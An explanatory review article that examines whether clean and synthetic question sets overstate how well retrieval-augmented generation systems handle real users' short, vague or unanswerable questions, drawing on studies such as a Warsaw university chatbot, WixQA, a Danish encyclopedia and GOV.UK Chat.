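# Do Clean Benchmarks Overstate How Well Retrieval-Augmented Systems Handle Noisy and Unanswerable Questions?

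## What does a retrieval benchmark measure, and where do its questions come from?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches a collection of documents, called the corpus, and a language model answers a question using the passages that the search returns. Companies use RAG for customer service, staff help desks and questions about product manuals, because it lets a model draw on documents that were not part of its training. Developers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with reference answers, to help them choose between RAG systems. Most of these questions are clean, meaning that they are well formed and self-contained, and that the testers know the corpus contains the answer. Users also ask questions that are short, misspelt or vague, and some that no document in the corpus can answer. How well a score on clean questions predicts performance on the others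 depends on what the score measures and how the benchmark's makers obtained their questions.

### From question to answer

*Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020) gives a now standard example of the search problem. Someone asks "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?", and the corpus contains a passage that describes Sala Baker as the actor best known for playing the villain Sauron.

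Before a system takes any questions, its developer cuts the corpus into passages. Karpukhin and colleagues cut the English Wikipedia of December 2018 into blocks of 100 words and put the article's title in front of each, which gave 21,015,324 passages. There is no standard length. In *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025) tested company help systems using passages of 1,000 words, each sharing 200 words with its neighbour. Because of the overlap, a sentence near a cut keeps its surrounding text in at least one passage.

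Sparse retrieval matches a question to passages by the words they share. The usual method, BM25, scores each passage by adding up a weight for every shared word. Rare words weigh more than common ones, each repetition of a word adds less than the last, and a match counts for less in a long passage. The example question shares "lord" and "rings" with many passages, and "bad guy" doesn't raise the score of the passage about Sala Baker, which contains "villain" instead.

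Dense retrieval tries to compare meanings. One neural network turns the question into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and another does the same for each passage. In the 2020 system, each vector had 768 numbers. The similarity of a question and a passage is the dot product of their vectors, sim(q, p) = E(q) · E(p). Each training example combines a question with one passage that answers it and several that do not, and training adjusts the networks so that the answering passage has the highest similarity. After enough training, the vectors for "bad guy" and "villain" are close together. The passage vectors can be computed in advance and stored in an index, so only the question's vector has to be computed when the question comes in.

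Dense retrieval loses some precision about names. *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering* (Lee, Chang and Toutanova, 2019) gives the example of a question about when *Diary of a Wimpy Kid: Double Down* came out. The paper's dense system, which used vectors of only 128 numbers, picked a passage about the original *Diary of a Wimpy Kid* and answered with a date in 2007. BM25 found the right book, which was published in November 2016. Hybrid retrieval combines the two methods. Karpukhin and colleagues took the top 2,000 passages from each and re-ranked the combined set by the BM25 score plus 1.1 times the dense similarity.

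The retriever then passes its first few results, often five, to the language model along with the question and an instruction. Van Elburg and colleagues also instructed the model to reject a question if the passages did not answer it. Given the Sala Baker passage, the model can answer "Sauron" or "Sala Baker". A human reader might accept either, but a benchmark scores the answer against its reference answer.

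### Three measures on three questions

To score the search, someone has to mark in advance which documents (or passages, if the search returns passages) contain the answer to each question. These are the gold documents, and the list of gold documents for every question is called the relevance judgments. Hit@5 is the share of questions with a gold document among the first five results. nDCG@10 also depends on where the relevant documents rank. A relevant document at rank *i* scores 1/log₂(*i* + 1). The tester adds up these scores over the first ten results and divides by the sum for the best possible ordering, so the result lies between 0 and 1. Answer accuracy is the share of final answers that agree with the reference answer, regardless of what the search returned.

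Take three questions that Lee and colleagues printed from their test data, and suppose that a system performs on them as follows.

| Question | Rank of the gold document | Hit@5 | nDCG@10 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does the zip in zip code stand for? | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | "Zone Improvement Plan" (right) |
| What is the New Orleans Saints symbol called? | 4 | 1 | 0.43 | "SkyDome" (wrong) |
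| How many senators per state in the US? | 8 | 0 | 0.32 | "two" (right) |
| Average | | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.67 |

With one gold document per question, the best possible sum is 1, so the middle figures are 1/log₂(5) and 1/log₂(9). Hit@5 and answer accuracy are equal, but the failures they count are on different questions. On the Saints question, the system retrieved the evidence but misread it. On the senators question, the evidence was not in the first five results, but the model still gave the right number, presumably from memory. A reader who saw only the accuracy figure would credit the search with that answer.

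All of this assumes that each question has a gold document. A question without one always scores 0 on Hit@5, however well the system performs, and its nDCG@10 is undefined because the calculation divides zero by zero. Retrieval tests therefore leave such questions out or need a separate way to score them.

The marks also contain errors, so the scores are less reliable than their decimal places suggest. Karpukhin and colleagues counted a retrieval as successful if a passage contained the answer string. In an example from Lee and colleagues, the answer to how many districts Alabama has is "seven", which also appears in a passage about Alabama being one of seven states that tax food at the full rate. Such false matches raise the retriever's score. Missing marks lower it, because a retriever gets no credit for a good passage that nobody marked.

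Some testers have a second language model, called an LLM judge, grade the output without reference answers. *RAGBench* (Friel, Belyi and Sanyal, 2024) defines context relevance as the length of the relevant text divided by the length of everything retrieved, so 3 relevant sentences out of 12 give 0.25. Adherence, which others call faithfulness, measures whether the passages support every part of the answer. Neither measure checks whether the answer is true, so a model that accurately repeats an outdated passage gets full marks for adherence.

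### Writing questions from a passage

A quick way to get questions with known answers is to have people write them from a passage that contains the answers. For *SQuAD*, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) paid crowd workers to read a Wikipedia paragraph, write up to five questions about it and highlight the words that answered each one. This produced 107,785 questions on 536 articles.

A person who writes a question while looking at the paragraph tends to reuse its vocabulary. To discourage this, Rajpurkar and colleagues told the workers to use their own words and disabled copying from the paragraph, but this helped only partly. One of their sample questions asks where water droplets collide with ice crystals to form precipitation, and the paragraph has a sentence on how precipitation forms when droplets collide with other drops or ice crystals "within a cloud". BM25 ranks text by the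 words it shares with the question, and nearly every content word in this question appears in the paragraph.

Lee and colleagues also note that question writers who already know the answer can drop hints about it. They cite a SQuAD question about which club, other than the Automobile Club of Southern California, "chose to simplify the divide". Someone who needed the information would be unlikely to know to mention the divide. The question is also unclear without its paragraph, a defect that Karpukhin and colleagues found in many SQuAD questions when they used the set to test search over all of Wikipedia. Writing questions from a given paragraph therefore adds word overlap and unnatural detail. SQuAD also lacks keyword queries, because its writers were asked for questions, and the original version had no unanswerable questions (the 2018 edition, SQuAD 2.0, added some).

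### Search logs, after filtering

Search engine logs contain many authentic questions, which people ask because they need the answer themselves. The two best-known datasets drawn from such logs include only questions that passed certain filters, and these filters considerably affect which kinds of questions remain.

For *Natural Questions* (2019), Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues began with Google queries of at least eight words that several users had issued within a short time. They kept queries that matched one of a few patterns and had a Wikipedia page among Google's top five results. Some patterns required an opening "who", "when" or "where" followed by certain verb forms. Others required several named entities together with a word such as a verb or adjective, or a noun phrase naming a category in a particular position. Annotators then read the Wikipedia page and marked a long answer,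 typically a paragraph, and a short one if they could. They found a long answer for 49 percent of the questions and a short or yes/no answer for 36 percent. Kwiatkowski and colleagues deliberately kept the 51 percent with no annotated answer.

The eight-word minimum excludes most of what people type into a search box. Requiring that several users asked the same question probably also excludes many odd spellings and private concerns, but many of the remaining questions still have more than one reasonable reading. The Wikipedia requirement excludes questions for which the search engine found no suitable page.

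Most RAG research uses a further reduced, open-domain version that Lee and colleagues made. They kept only questions with a short answer, dropped answers of more than five tokens (words or pieces of words) and removed the page that came with each question, so that a system has to search for it. This leaves 87,925 of the original 307,373 training questions, about 29 percent, and excludes the half that had no answer.

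There is a reason beyond convenience to leave out the "no answer" label. In the original data, it means that the given page has no answer, but another page may well have one. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?* (2020), which tests models answering from memory, leaves out the label on the reasonable ground that it is nearly impossible to predict without the page. Restoring it for a whole corpus would mean establishing that no document there answers the question, which is much more work than reading one page.

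Microsoft's *MS MARCO* dataset has rougher questions. Bajaj, Campos and colleagues (2016) sampled 1,010,916 of them from Bing's logs, using a trained classifier to remove queries that were not questions, such as searches for a particular website. They left the wording unedited, so the questions include typing errors, abbreviations ("will I qualify for osap if i'm new in Canada") and bare keywords like "barack obama age". For each question, human editors received about ten passages from Bing and either wrote an answer from them or marked the question as unanswerable from those passages. One of the original tasks required systems to return "No Answer Present" in such cases.

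The same data are also used to test retrieval alone. This test again leaves out the unanswerable questions, because its relevance judgments are the passages that editors used in their answers, and a question for which an editor used no passage has no judgment. Bajaj and colleagues add that editors did not have to mark every useful passage, so the judgments are incomplete even for the questions that have them.

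Collections that combine several datasets can contain fewer real user questions than their descriptions suggest. RAGBench combines twelve datasets, and Friel and colleagues describe all of them as representing "real-world user queries". According to their table, only two consist of questions that users asked: MS MARCO and a set of posts from IBM's technical forums. These two supply roughly 6 percent of the training examples. The rest come from experts, paid annotators, a language model and a procedure that turns article titles into questions.

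### Composing questions from several facts

Some benchmarks test whether a system can combine information from different documents. For *HotpotQA*, Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) showed crowd workers two related Wikipedia paragraphs, usually connected by a hyperlink, and asked them to write a question that required both. A typical question asks for the former band of the Mother Love Bone member who died just before the album "Apple" came out. To answer it, a system must identify the singer Andrew Wood and then find his former band, Malfunkshun.

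The workers had to use complete names, so most of the questions are unambiguous even when a system searches all of Wikipedia. To make the test harder, Yang and colleagues trained a model on the questions that needed more than one paragraph, then moved the 60 percent it answered correctly and with high confidence into the training data. They drew the development and test sets from the remaining questions.

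Even so, systems found shortcuts. If a passage mentions only one person known for a satirical novel, a model can answer a question about that person's novel without working out who the person is. *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) points out that a model that gets each step right with probability *p* completes *k* steps with probability at most *p* to the power *k*. With *p* = 0.9 and four steps, that limit is 0.66, so a model that can guess the last step correctly more often than this will score higher than one that works through every step.

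They therefore built questions by joining simpler ones. They took single-step questions from five existing datasets, including SQuAD and Natural Questions, and joined two wherever the answer to one was a name that occurred in the other. They then removed that name from the second question and discarded the pair if trained models could still answer it. Only 26.5 percent of the second questions passed this filter. Crowd workers rewrote the surviving chains of two to four steps as 24,814 single-sentence questions. One asks when Napoleon occupied a city that it doesn't name. To identify the city, a system must work out which woman introduced the Louis XVI style at court, who her mother was and where her mother died.

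People rarely need to ask questions in the form that the composed sets use. These questions are clean, meaning explicit, grammatical and answerable, but they are still hard. On MuSiQue, the best model of 2021 scored 49.8 for word overlap with the reference answer, while people scored 78.0. A system may well score lower on such a set than it would on everyday questions.

MuSiQue also has a fuller version, in which every question appears twice, once with its evidence and once with paragraphs that lack the answer to one of the steps. A system must indicate whether the paragraphs are sufficient, and it gets no points for the pair if it makes a mistake on either copy. Researchers can easily overlook this version. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), for example, evaluates its models on the 2,417 answerable development questions.

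### Letting a language model write the questions

A company with its own documents has no public benchmark for them, and writing one by hand is expensive. The common substitute is a set of synthetic questions, which a language model writes from documents in the corpus. Because each question starts from a chosen document, the tester knows the gold document in advance and needs no annotator. *Retrieval-augmented reasoning with lean language models* (2025) used GPT-4o to write its test queries this way. Van Elburg and colleagues list two widely used evaluation frameworks, Ragas and ARES, among those that use synthetic questions.

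*ARES* (Saad-Falcon, Potts and colleagues, 2023) uses synthetic questions to train the LLM judges that later grade a system. A language model writes questions and answers from individual passages, and ARES keeps a question only if a retriever, given the question, ranks the source passage first. This filter is sensible for training a judge because it removes questions too garbled to lead back to their source. If a tester used it on a test set and then measured the same retriever, that retriever would get a perfect Hit@5 by construction, and similar retrievers would also benefit. The filter would also discard vague questions, which are the kind that people send.

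Even without such a filter, van Elburg and colleagues found that their synthetic questions were more specific and technical than human ones. One dataset includes human questions as open as how many state parks there are in Virginia. For that dataset, GPT-4o generated "What award did Ethan Peck win at the 2009 Sonoma International Film Festival?", where the name, year and event point directly to one passage.

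Copied wording is the easier problem to fix. *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?* (2026) describes a synthetic set whose makers removed questions that shared phrases with the evidence and paraphrased the rest. They then ran BM25, a keyword search method, as a check. It rarely ranked the right passage first, so the questions had not simply copied the passage. Researchers can also instruct the generator to be vague, as in the lean-models study. Both measures change the wording of the questions, but neither produces questions about something the documents leave out, because the model still starts from a document that contains the answer.

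### Three things that "overstate" can mean

One way clean benchmarks might overstate performance is by giving a system a higher score than it would get on its users' questions. A tester can check this by running the same system on both sets of questions and comparing the scores. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) reports a Hit@5 of 0.82 to 0.90 on synthetic questions about a university and 0.53 to 0.55 on authentic ones. A gap like this matters to anyone deciding whether a system is good enough to release, but much less to someone choosing between two systems if both scores drop by the same amount.

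The claim may also mean that benchmarks rank systems in the wrong order, and testing that requires several systems and both kinds of questions. The clearest case is the comparison of BM25 with dense retrieval. The table shows the share of questions for which Karpukhin and colleagues found the answer string in the first 20 passages, and the share of final answers that were exactly correct in earlier experiments by Lee and colleagues.

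| Test set | What the question writer knew | First 20 passages: BM25 / dense | Correct answers: BM25 / dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | neither answer nor passage | 59.1 / 78.4 | 26.5 / 33.3 |
| WebQuestions | neither | 55.0 / 73.2 | 17.7 / 36.4 |
| CuratedTREC | neither | 70.9 / 79.8 | 21.3 / 30.1 |
| TriviaQA | the answer | 66.9 / 79.4 | 47.1 / 45.0 |
| SQuAD | the answer and the passage | 68.8 / 63.2 | 33.2 / 20.2 |

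A developer who had tested only on SQuAD would have picked BM25, the wrong choice for people with real information needs. Lee and colleagues attributed SQuAD's misleading result to question writers already knowing the answer. But a better dense retriever later overtook BM25 on TriviaQA, which suggests that seeing the passage while writing the question skews results more. SQuAD's questions also come from so few articles that they are poor training data for a dense retriever, which explains part of the result. Sparse retrieval can still be the better method for some questions. On company questions full of exact terms, *BM25 Wins at Scale* (2026) reports 60 to 64 percent for BM25 and 50 to 52 percent for dense retrieval, even after rewording.

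Evidence is mixed on whether synthetic questions rank systems in the same order as human-written ones. Van Elburg and colleagues ranked systems on human and synthetic versions of four datasets and compared the rankings with Kendall's tau. Tau is the share of system pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so it is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. When the systems differed only in their retrieval settings, the rankings mostly agreed, with an average tau of 0.84 when answers were scored by the wording they shared with a reference answer. When the systems differed in the language model (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and a Llama model), agreement was often low and sometimes negative. The experiments were small, with about 100 questions of each type per dataset. Four retrieval settings make only six pairs, so swapping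 two neighbours lowers tau from 1 to 0.67. The synthetic questions gave higher scores throughout, even where they ranked the systems correctly, which shows that synthetic questions can inflate scores without changing the ranking.

The remaining complaint is that a benchmark leaves out something the system will have to do. Comparing scores cannot reveal this, because the relevant questions are missing from the test. The gap shows only in how the makers chose the questions and how they treated refusals, in which a system declines to answer because it has found no supported answer. Van Elburg and colleagues used only answerable questions and gave refusals zero on every quality measure, so a system could score higher by guessing than by refusing.

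Suppose a more cautious system uses the same retriever and gives the same answers to the three questions about zip codes, the Saints and senators, except that it refuses whenever the first five passages lack the answer. It declines the question about senators, so its accuracy falls to 0.33, half that of the system that guessed. If we add three questions that the corpus cannot answer and count a refusal as correct, the system that guessed answers all three and still has two right out of six, while the cautious system refuses all three and has four.

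## How much do scores fall on questions that real users ask?

When researchers test one system on both benchmark questions and questions from real users, it nearly always scores lower on the users' questions, but the size of the gap varies widely. One comparison of search systems found a difference of about 0.06 in nDCG@10, while a test of a university chatbot found a drop of up to 37 points in Hit@5. The gap varies partly because the users and corpora differ, and partly because testers handled awkward questions differently before scoring.

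### A chatbot for students in Warsaw

The large drop comes from *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, in which Filip Kucia and Barbara Gawlik tested MiNIonek, a chatbot at Warsaw University of Technology that answers students' questions about timetables, scholarships and administrative procedures from one faculty's web pages and PDFs. They had Google's Gemini Notebook write 1,851 questions from these documents, using its default settings. To collect real questions, they asked enrolled students what they had recently needed to know, because no usage logs existed yet. After removing duplicates, they had 322 questions from 89 students.

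The students' questions averaged 6.8 words and the synthetic ones 15.7. A synthetic question might be about the administrative conditions a student must meet to register for the next semester, while students wrote "Session end date?" or just "Timetable?". The topics also differed. Class schedules made up 27 percent of the students' questions but 8 percent of the synthetic ones, and the share of questions about thesis procedures was about five times as large in the synthetic set.

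Two students at the faculty, who had put the corpus together, looked for the page that answered each student question. They found one for 165 questions. The other 157, or 49 percent, needed live data or details about the student, or were too vague to match to a single page. The answers to the 165 matched questions come from only 53 sources, and the academic calendar answers a quarter of these questions. The synthetic questions are spread over 165 sources, none of which accounts for more than 5.5 percent of them.

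Kucia and Gawlik scored three search configurations that all used the bge-m3 embedding model. Two were dense and ran on different databases, and one was hybrid.

| Configuration | Hit@5, synthetic (1,851) | Hit@5, authentic (165) | Seconds per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, ChromaDB database | 0.820 | 0.527 | 0.33 |
| Dense, Qdrant database | 0.849 | 0.545 | 1.57 |
| Hybrid, Qdrant database | 0.896 | 0.527 | 2.70 |

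The 95 percent confidence intervals for the three drops all fall between 22 and 44 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The difference in size between the two sets is not a plausible explanation either. When Kucia and Gawlik drew 1,000 random samples of 165 synthetic questions, the hybrid system never scored below 0.824. The drop also appeared in six of the seven largest topics shared by the two sets. Class schedules were the exception, because a student's bare keyword easily matched the main schedule page, while the generator's more elaborate questions caused retrieval errors.

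These scores concern the search alone. A newer language model writing the answers would leave them unchanged, unless it also rewrote the queries.

### Checking the Warsaw figures

The hybrid system's authentic score of 0.53 covers only the 165 of 322 student questions that had a page. Counting the other 157 as misses would lower the score to 87/322, or 0.27, but that would be unfair because even a perfect retriever could reach only 165/322, or 0.51. It would also count correct refusals as failures. When a question depends on a student's own record, the system should refuse or refer the student to the faculty office, and Hit@5 can't credit either response. The two topics that students asked about most had pages less often than average, with one for only 47 percent of the questions about class schedules and 30 percent of those about syllabuses and electives.

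A program that ignored the question and always returned the five most requested pages would score 0.545 on the authentic set, equal to the best of the three configurations. It would score only 0.233 on the synthetic set, where questions are spread more evenly across pages. This does not make the retriever worthless, because nobody could pick those five pages without first collecting the students' questions, and the program would never return any of the other 48 pages. But heavy demand for a few pages ought to make a question set easier, and scores still fell on the authentic set.

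It also means a few documents can strongly affect the result. About 42 of the 165 questions depend on the academic calendar. If the system had indexed that one document badly, Hit@5 could have fallen by up to 25 points for a reason that has little to do with how students phrase their questions.

Kucia and Gawlik also argue that synthetic questions would lead a developer to choose the wrong retriever, since the hybrid system came first on those and dense retrieval came first on the authentic ones. The evidence for this reversal is thin. On the 165 authentic questions, dense retrieval had 90 hits (0.545) and the hybrid system had 87 (0.527), and the questions are not independent because students typically contributed several each. Adding BM25 raised Hit@5 by 4.7 points on the synthetic set, but a gain of that size would be only about eight authentic questions, and a sample this small could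 easily miss it. Oddly, the hybrid system's authentic scores also match those of the ChromaDB system to three decimals on all five of the paper's measures, although the two search in different ways. The data do show that hybrid retrieval took longer and brought no visible benefit on the students' questions.

Kucia and Gawlik acknowledge that people may write less in a survey than they would to a chatbot. Finding relevant documents might therefore be somewhat easier for real users' questions.

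### The same comparison at a help centre

*WixQA* (Cohen, Burg and colleagues, 2025) also supports the Warsaw result. It introduces three question sets based on the 6,221 help articles of Wix, which provides website-building tools. For the first set, GPT-4o wrote one synthetic question per article. The second contains 200 queries that customers sent to support, with answers written by Wix's experts. For the third, a language model condensed customers' conversations with a support chatbot into 200 short questions and answers, which experts checked by following the instructions themselves.

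GPT-4o then scored, from 0 to 1, how much of each reference answer appeared in the five retrieved articles (context recall) and how well the final answer matched the reference (factuality). The ranges below cover four answering models: Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

| Questions | Median length in tokens | Answers needing several articles | Context recall, BM25 | Context recall, dense | Factuality |
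|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 24 | 0% | 0.95–0.96 | 0.96–0.97 | 0.83–0.87 |
| Customers' own | 19 | 27% | 0.72–0.73 | 0.81 | 0.72–0.85 |
| Condensed from conversations | 12 | 14% | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.63–0.77 |

Context recall is roughly 15 to 24 points lower on customers' own questions than on synthetic ones. The drop is larger, at 30 to 40 points, on the condensed questions. Untidy wording cannot be the main cause, because the condensed questions are tidier than the originals and an automatic filter had already removed those that were ambiguous or that the help centre could not answer. The need to combine articles cannot be the main cause either, because only 14 percent of the condensed questions required it, too few to explain a drop of that size. Perhaps condensing a conversation into a dozen tokens removes details that a search engine could have used.

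Answer quality fell less than retrieval quality. With dense retrieval, GPT-4o's context recall fell from 0.96 to 0.81, but its factuality fell only from 0.87 to 0.85. Gemini 2.0 Flash's factuality fell further, from 0.84 to 0.76. GPT-4o may have filled the gaps with information about Wix from its training, or the judge may have given high scores to answers that got the essentials right. A test of final answers alone would have made customers' questions look barely harder for GPT-4o.

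The type of question also affects the choice of retriever. On synthetic questions, dense retrieval beats BM25 by a point or two, too little to justify any extra cost or effort. It leads by eight or nine points on customers' own questions and by twelve on the condensed ones. In this case, synthetic questions rank the two methods in the same order but greatly understate the difference between them.

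### What the experts threw out

Wix's experts discarded any question-and-answer pair that failed their checks, so the test tended to leave out questions that the help centre answered badly. Van Elburg and colleagues found lower scores on human questions in all four of their datasets, but two of the four contain no questions from users of a RAG system. These are SQuAD and ASQA, which consists of ambiguous questions about Wikipedia. The other two come from assistants that the software company Pega deployed internally, one for its product Launchpad and one for sales.

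For the Launchpad set, a domain expert kept only "relevant and sensible questions" from the logs, which left 94, and then corrected the assistant's own answers to produce the reference answers. The sales set has 99 questions, and its reference answers are also edited responses from the assistant. The comparison is therefore between synthetic questions and a filtered selection of what people asked. Including the discarded questions would probably have widened the gap, but nobody can tell by how much without them. Reference answers that began as one system's output may also favour similar systems.

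In these data, rankings from synthetic and human questions generally agreed well for retrieval settings and poorly for language models, but agreement on retrieval settings varied by measure. Van Elburg and colleagues compared systems that retrieved one, five or ten passages. On synthetic questions, context precision, which is higher when useful passages rank near the top, was high at every setting, so the first passage was usually enough. On most of the human sets, the system limited to one passage did clearly worse. Kendall's tau between the synthetic and human rankings averaged only 0.08 for context precision, against 0.84 for the best word-overlap measure.

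GPT-4o wrote the synthetic questions and their reference answers, which may have favoured language models that answer in GPT-4o's style. This cannot fully explain why the models' rankings disagreed, because they also disagreed on faithfulness and answer relevance, two measures that use no reference answer. Changing the questions was therefore enough to reorder the models.

### A smaller gap under fuller marking

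The gap shrinks considerably when experts judge many passages for every question. In *Synthetic Test Collections for Retrieval Evaluation*, Rahmani, Craswell and colleagues (2024) used 31 search systems entered in the 2023 round of TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations. Each system answered 51 real queries and 31 synthetic ones, 18 written by GPT-4 and 13 by a smaller model, T5. Professional assessors graded the top ten passages from every system for each query.

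The systems again scored higher on synthetic queries than on real ones, but they ranked in much the same order on both, with a Kendall's tau of 0.82. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues, 2025) later analysed the same data and estimated that a query written by GPT-4 raised nDCG@10 by 0.059 under human grading, after allowing for factors such as the query's length and difficulty. Having GPT-4 grade the passages raised scores by 0.207, over three times as much.

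Assessors had thrown out about two thirds of the generated queries, including those with too few or too many relevant passages, so the remaining synthetic queries were better than a generator's unfiltered output. Even so, the way relevant pages were marked probably explains part of the contrast with Warsaw. The real TREC queries had about 120 passages each that were at least partly relevant, while the synthetic ones had between 72 and 78. If a tester marks only one page per question, a system loses more credit for unmarked good results on a short, general question than on a long, specific one.

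Marking only one passage as relevant can also badly distort the ranking. When Rahmani and colleagues counted only the passage that a synthetic query came from as relevant, tau against the real queries fell from 0.82 to 0.16. Many RAG tests use this shortcut. It did not fail in the retrieval rankings by van Elburg and colleagues, but they scored the final answers and compared only four settings of one system.

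### An encyclopedia where the error ran both ways

In every comparison so far, synthetic questions made the search look better than it was. In *The Coverage Illusion*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) report a case in which synthetic questions made a resource-intensive search method look better than it was and, in some versions, made a lightweight one look worse. They tested five methods on the Danish National Encyclopedia, which has about 240,000 articles, using 1,000 queries from its logs and three synthetic sets of 1,000. GPT-5.2 wrote the first set from the articles. GPT-3.5 Turbo then rewrote that set twice, once as short keyword phrases and once as conversational questions.

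The faster methods search with the user's own words. Hybrid retrieval, the best of them, took an average of 37 seconds from query to answer. HyDE, the slowest method, took 96 seconds. It has a language model write an imaginary article that answers the query, then looks for real passages whose vectors are close to the article's. This can help with a query like "Menneskets anatomi" ("Human anatomy"), which gives dense retrieval very little information.

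The main measure is coverage, the share of queries for which the search returned at least one source, relevant or not. An LLM judge, Qwen3-32B, separately graded the relevance of the sources from 1 to 5. The middle column below counts only queries whose sources got 4 or more, meaning that most of the sources were on topic.

| Method | Some source, real queries | Mostly relevant sources, real queries | Some source, synthetic sets |
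|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 62.6% | 48.5% | 57–79% |
| Hybrid | 72.2% | 56.9% | 62–79% |
| HyDE | 86.4% | 72.5% | 93–95% |

HyDE found sources for 93 to 95 percent of synthetic queries but only 86.4 percent of real ones. Its lead over hybrid retrieval was 32.9 points on the synthetic keyword set and 14.2 points on real queries. A developer who tested only on the keyword set would have expected more than twice the benefit that HyDE gave on real queries. Hybrid retrieval scored lower on the keyword set than on real queries, but it scored higher on the synthetic set that suited it best, where it found sources for about 79 percent of queries.

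Hybrid retrieval returned nothing for 27.8 percent of real queries and for roughly 21 to 38 percent of synthetic queries, depending on the set. Hussain and Nielbo, however, say that synthetic queries suggest a need for a language model in over 90 percent of cases, while only 27.8 percent of real queries need one. These two figures aren't comparable, because the figure of over 90 percent appears to be HyDE's coverage, which includes all the queries that hybrid retrieval could have handled too.

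The 27.8 percent is also a low estimate of how often hybrid retrieval falls short. Hybrid retrieval returned mostly relevant sources for 56.9 percent of real queries, so for the other 43 percent it found nothing or material that was partly or wholly off topic. Under this stricter standard, HyDE's lead grows slightly, to 15.6 points.

Hussain and Nielbo got a sounder result when they tested a combination of the methods, running hybrid retrieval first and using a language model only if the search found nothing. The judge scored answers from 1 to 5 for faithfulness and relevance, with an automatic 1 if no source was found. On real queries, the combination averaged 4.08 and HyDE alone 3.94, a difference too consistent over 1,000 queries to be chance. On two of the three synthetic sets, the keyword set and the original set, HyDE alone scored higher, by 0.14 and 0.05. On the third, the conversational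 set, the two were practically level. A developer relying on either of the first two sets would therefore have chosen HyDE alone, which was slower and worse for the encyclopedia's users. HyDE alone averaged about 4.61 on each synthetic set, 0.67 above its score on real queries.

HyDE can worsen results when the query already names the right article, because the imaginary article it generates may shift the search towards neighbouring topics. Among the 722 real queries for which hybrid retrieval found sources, HyDE and hybrid retrieval tied on 60 percent. Hybrid retrieval scored higher on 21 percent, by an average of 2.0 points, and HyDE scored higher on 19 percent, by an average of 1.3 points.

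These results also suggest that BM25 can help with short questions, which complicates the idea from Warsaw that it is no use for them. In the Danish encyclopedia, adding BM25 to dense retrieval raised coverage on real queries by almost ten points, although their median length was under six words. Query length is a poor guide to which method suits a query, probably because short queries can contain very different kinds of words. An encyclopedia user often types the name of the thing, which is also the title of its article, while a student who types "Timetable?" may be using a word that occurs on many pages.

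Synthetic queries of about the same length as real ones still behaved differently. The Danish keyword set had a median of 6 words, nearly the same as the logs, but it overstated HyDE's benefit more than any other set. Its queries contained more descriptive terms. One, for example, combined Impressionism, French painting, the nineteenth century and style.

Language models can write vague questions of roughly the right difficulty, at least when the task has a recognisable style to copy and each question has a known answer. In *DS@GT at TREC TOT 2025* (2026), Gemini and GPT-4o wrote queries for a task in which people describe something whose name they cannot recall. Sparse, dense and language-model retrieval all performed about as well on these queries as on the task's own, except that dense retrieval found more of the right pages in its first 1,000 results for the task's own queries.

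### Systems already in use

Comparing question sets before release leaves out much of what happens in use, such as follow-up questions and documents that nobody thought to add. Few deployment studies report both a benchmark score and usage results for the same corpus, so this research identifies the problems a benchmark missed more reliably than it measures how far scores fall.

Wang, Harjono and Lawrence (2025), in *Towards Reliable Agents*, built a benchmark of questions that GPT-4o wrote from seven textbooks, and also ran an assistant for a computer science course at the University of British Columbia. On the benchmark, GPT-4o mini's answers had an average similarity to the reference answers of 0.854 when the system had to search for the right passage, and 0.886 when the model received it directly. Wang and colleagues took the difference as a sign that better retrieval could improve such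 systems considerably.

In the course, teaching assistants reviewed 75 queries from 2023 and 451 from 2024. They classed 21.5 percent of the 2023 queries and 13.5 percent of the 2024 queries as invalid, meaning they had no answer. Excluding these, they judged 53.2 percent of the answers helpful in 2023 and 66.9 percent in 2024. The share of harmful or wrong responses fell from 10.1 to 6.2 percent.

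The biggest problem was missing material, which a benchmark cannot test if its questions are written from the documents. In 2024 the teaching assistants marked 86.3 percent of queries as needing material that the knowledge base lacked. Together, the percentages imply that at least half of these queries still received a helpful answer, presumably because GPT-4o mini's training had covered a good deal of programming. Wang and colleagues warn that the system tended to produce plausible but misleading answers when it lacked the relevant material.

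These figures do not measure how far scores drop between the benchmark and real use. The benchmark covered textbooks on subjects such as business law and psychology, not the course's own documents, and "helpful" is a different standard from similarity to a reference answer. The improvement between the two years could have come from new instructions, the change of model from GPT-4 to GPT-4o mini, or a store of earlier answers that handled about a fifth of the questions.

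*Marcel* (2025), a report on an assistant for university students, describes similar problems on a smaller scale. The assistant declined several questions because its knowledge base was incomplete or because the university's website did not contain the information. When students asked follow-up questions, they left out what they had already said, and the retriever returned irrelevant documents because it used only the new message. Even a hard benchmark of self-contained questions would not reveal this second problem.

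Results were more encouraging for GOV.UK Chat, a British government chatbot that answers from official guidance and now runs on Anthropic's Claude models. Its developers tested it on the public's own questions before launch. According to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions in a web version, and 641 people then asked 2,670 in a version inside the GOV.UK app. Experts and automated tools rated 90 percent of answers accurate, up from 76 percent in the earliest test. The chatbot answered 88 percent of the questions within its scope. If the 90 and 88 percent figures describe the same questions, about 79 percent of them received an accurate answer.

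The app version opened to all app users on 26 March 2026, without publicity. In the following weeks, more than 7,800 people asked over 15,000 questions, and the Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat launches* (2026) reports the same level of performance as in the pilot. The result probably carried over because the pilot and the launch drew on similar people using the same app. The agency's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes how the developers supplemented tests against reference answers with expert reading of conversation logs and continuous monitoring of live use.

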